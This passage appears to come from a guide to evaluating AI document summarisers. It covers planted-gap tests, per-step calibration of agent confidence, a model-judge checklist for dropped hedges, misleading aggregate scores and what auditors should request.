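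Results on filings clearly improved with the instruction to keep caveats, but the improvement on calls was within the margin of error. For the last row, an agent checked two models' summaries against the source and chose one. This wasn't clearly better than the instruction alone.

The study used models rather than financial analysts to make the decisions, and it measured whether a decision changed but not whether it was right. In a commercial forecasting product, predictions from summaries chosen this way correlated 8.3% more strongly with later share returns than predictions from the full documents. A changed decision can therefore be an improvement, so someone has to review a sample of the changes.

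A practice could run its scheduling program on the full letter and on the record, then compare the bookings. The program must be able to choose "hold". Otherwise, it could guess 50 mg from both texts, and the test would count the matching bookings as a success.

### Testing confidence at each step

A score that is accurate on average can be badly wrong at the last step, where the reader uses it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had agents estimate their chance of success at every step, then compared the estimates with the final outcome. Their protocol reports the signed gap at each stage:

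signed gap = average stated chance of success − share of runs that succeeded

A positive gap means overconfidence. Two models answered questions by looking up articles in at most six steps, and two carried out simulated household tasks in at most 50 steps.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.245 | +0.608 |
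| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four became more overconfident towards the end, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. For Qwen2.5-32B, the calibration error pooled across every step was 0.125, which mixed early underconfidence with late overconfidence. Rescaling the scores cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so a hospital that looked only at the pooled figure would have missed it.

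The protocol also compares the agent's confidence with a forecast based only on how many steps it has taken. On the household tasks, this forecast beat both models' stated confidence on calibration, ranking and overall accuracy. Llama's confidence had an AUC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher on the runs that failed. The step count did well because failing runs tended to last longer. On the questions, the forecast ranked runs less well than Gemini's confidence, so the hospital has to compare them on its own tasks. The forecast mustn't use a run's total length, which nobody knows until the run ends.

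Steps from the same run share an outcome, so Lin and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole runs. A practice that makes six test letters from one original should likewise resample the originals, because the six share handwriting and layout. Some runs also need to be long enough for the agent to summarise its own history, or the test will miss anything lost in that summary.

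### A checklist for a model judge

People can't read every summary in a large test, so a model may have to do some of the judging. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement of whether a summary is faithful into 30 questions, each scored from 1 to 10. The table paraphrases the six that concern certainty and adds invented errors that each should catch.

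| Question about the summary | Error it should catch |
|---|---|
| Does it present an uncertain or conditional claim as definite? | "Possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" |
| Does it add confidence or precision? | "About six weeks" becomes "exactly six weeks" |
| Do its words for likelihood match the source's? | "Likely" becomes "possible" |
| Does it drop hedges and so overstate a conclusion? | "The lungs appear clear" becomes "the lungs are clear" |
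| Does it keep track of who made each claim? | "The radiologist suspects" becomes "doctors agree" |
| Does it turn an early idea into an established fact? | "We wondered about a mass" becomes "a mass" |

"Yes" is a good answer to the third and fifth questions and a bad answer to the other four, so anyone who averages the scores should reverse one group first. It is also worth adding a question from another part of the list, which asks whether the summary reports something planned as already done, to catch "repeat film to rule out a mass" becoming "mass ruled out". The six questions don't cover smudges, missing pages or unasked questions, so they can't replace the planted gaps.

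With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the full list of questions and a small trained classifier averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 72.0% for the best rival method. Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. Scoring each group of questions in a separate call improved accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers didn't report how well the certainty questions work alone, or test them on medical letters. Like the judge in Belem and colleagues' trial, this judge could raise false alarms, so clinicians should check a sample of its verdicts.

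The judge and the summariser should come from different model families, since a model that misses a hedge while writing may miss it again while judging. It is worse to use one model both to create the right answers and to find the errors. In *CatchBench*, an item counted as a fault only if two labelling models agreed on it, so each of those models automatically found every fault when tested. Zhao and colleagues kept a separate model for their main comparison.

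### Scores that hide failures

Some common measures can stay high while the chain fails. Losing one word barely changes a similarity score, which is probably why BERTScore stayed high in Du and colleagues' tests. Word matching can mark "the scan can't exclude pneumonia" as wrong because "possible" is missing, and can pass a summary that attaches "possible" to the wrong diagnosis.

An average score can hide failures in the few fields that matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 planted gaps are in room numbers and 5 are in doses. If the chain handles 90 of the room numbers correctly but none of the doses, it scores 90%. But if a wrong room number costs £10 and a wrong dose costs £2,000, the chain has prevented £900 of a possible £10,950 in losses, or about 8%.

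The scoring program can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four scoring errors in two public rankings of AI agents. None caused a crash or an implausible result, so nobody could have spotted them from the scores alone. Before a test, someone should run the scoring program on a few records with known answers, including one with a lost hedge and one with a wrong dose.

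### What a buyer or auditor should request

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to approve a summariser. At a minimum, the supplier should provide:

| Result | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Planted gaps detected, delivered and acted on | Counts and 95% intervals for each kind of gap, with doses and allergies separate |
| False alarms on matched letters | Flags, plus the holds and phone calls they caused |
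| Paired flag test | Changes in decisions for both right and wrong values |
| Decisions from the source and from the summary | Flip rate, beside the rate from rereading the source |
| Confidence scores | Signed gap at each handoff where a program uses them |
| Unflagged errors | A human check of a random sample of ordinary summaries |
| Test conditions | Model versions, dates, prompts, document types and the full log |

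The auditor should rerun part of the test with letters the supplier hasn't seen, and rescore some of the logged records by hand. The results apply only to the versions tested, so a new model, form or scanner requires another run, starting with the doses.
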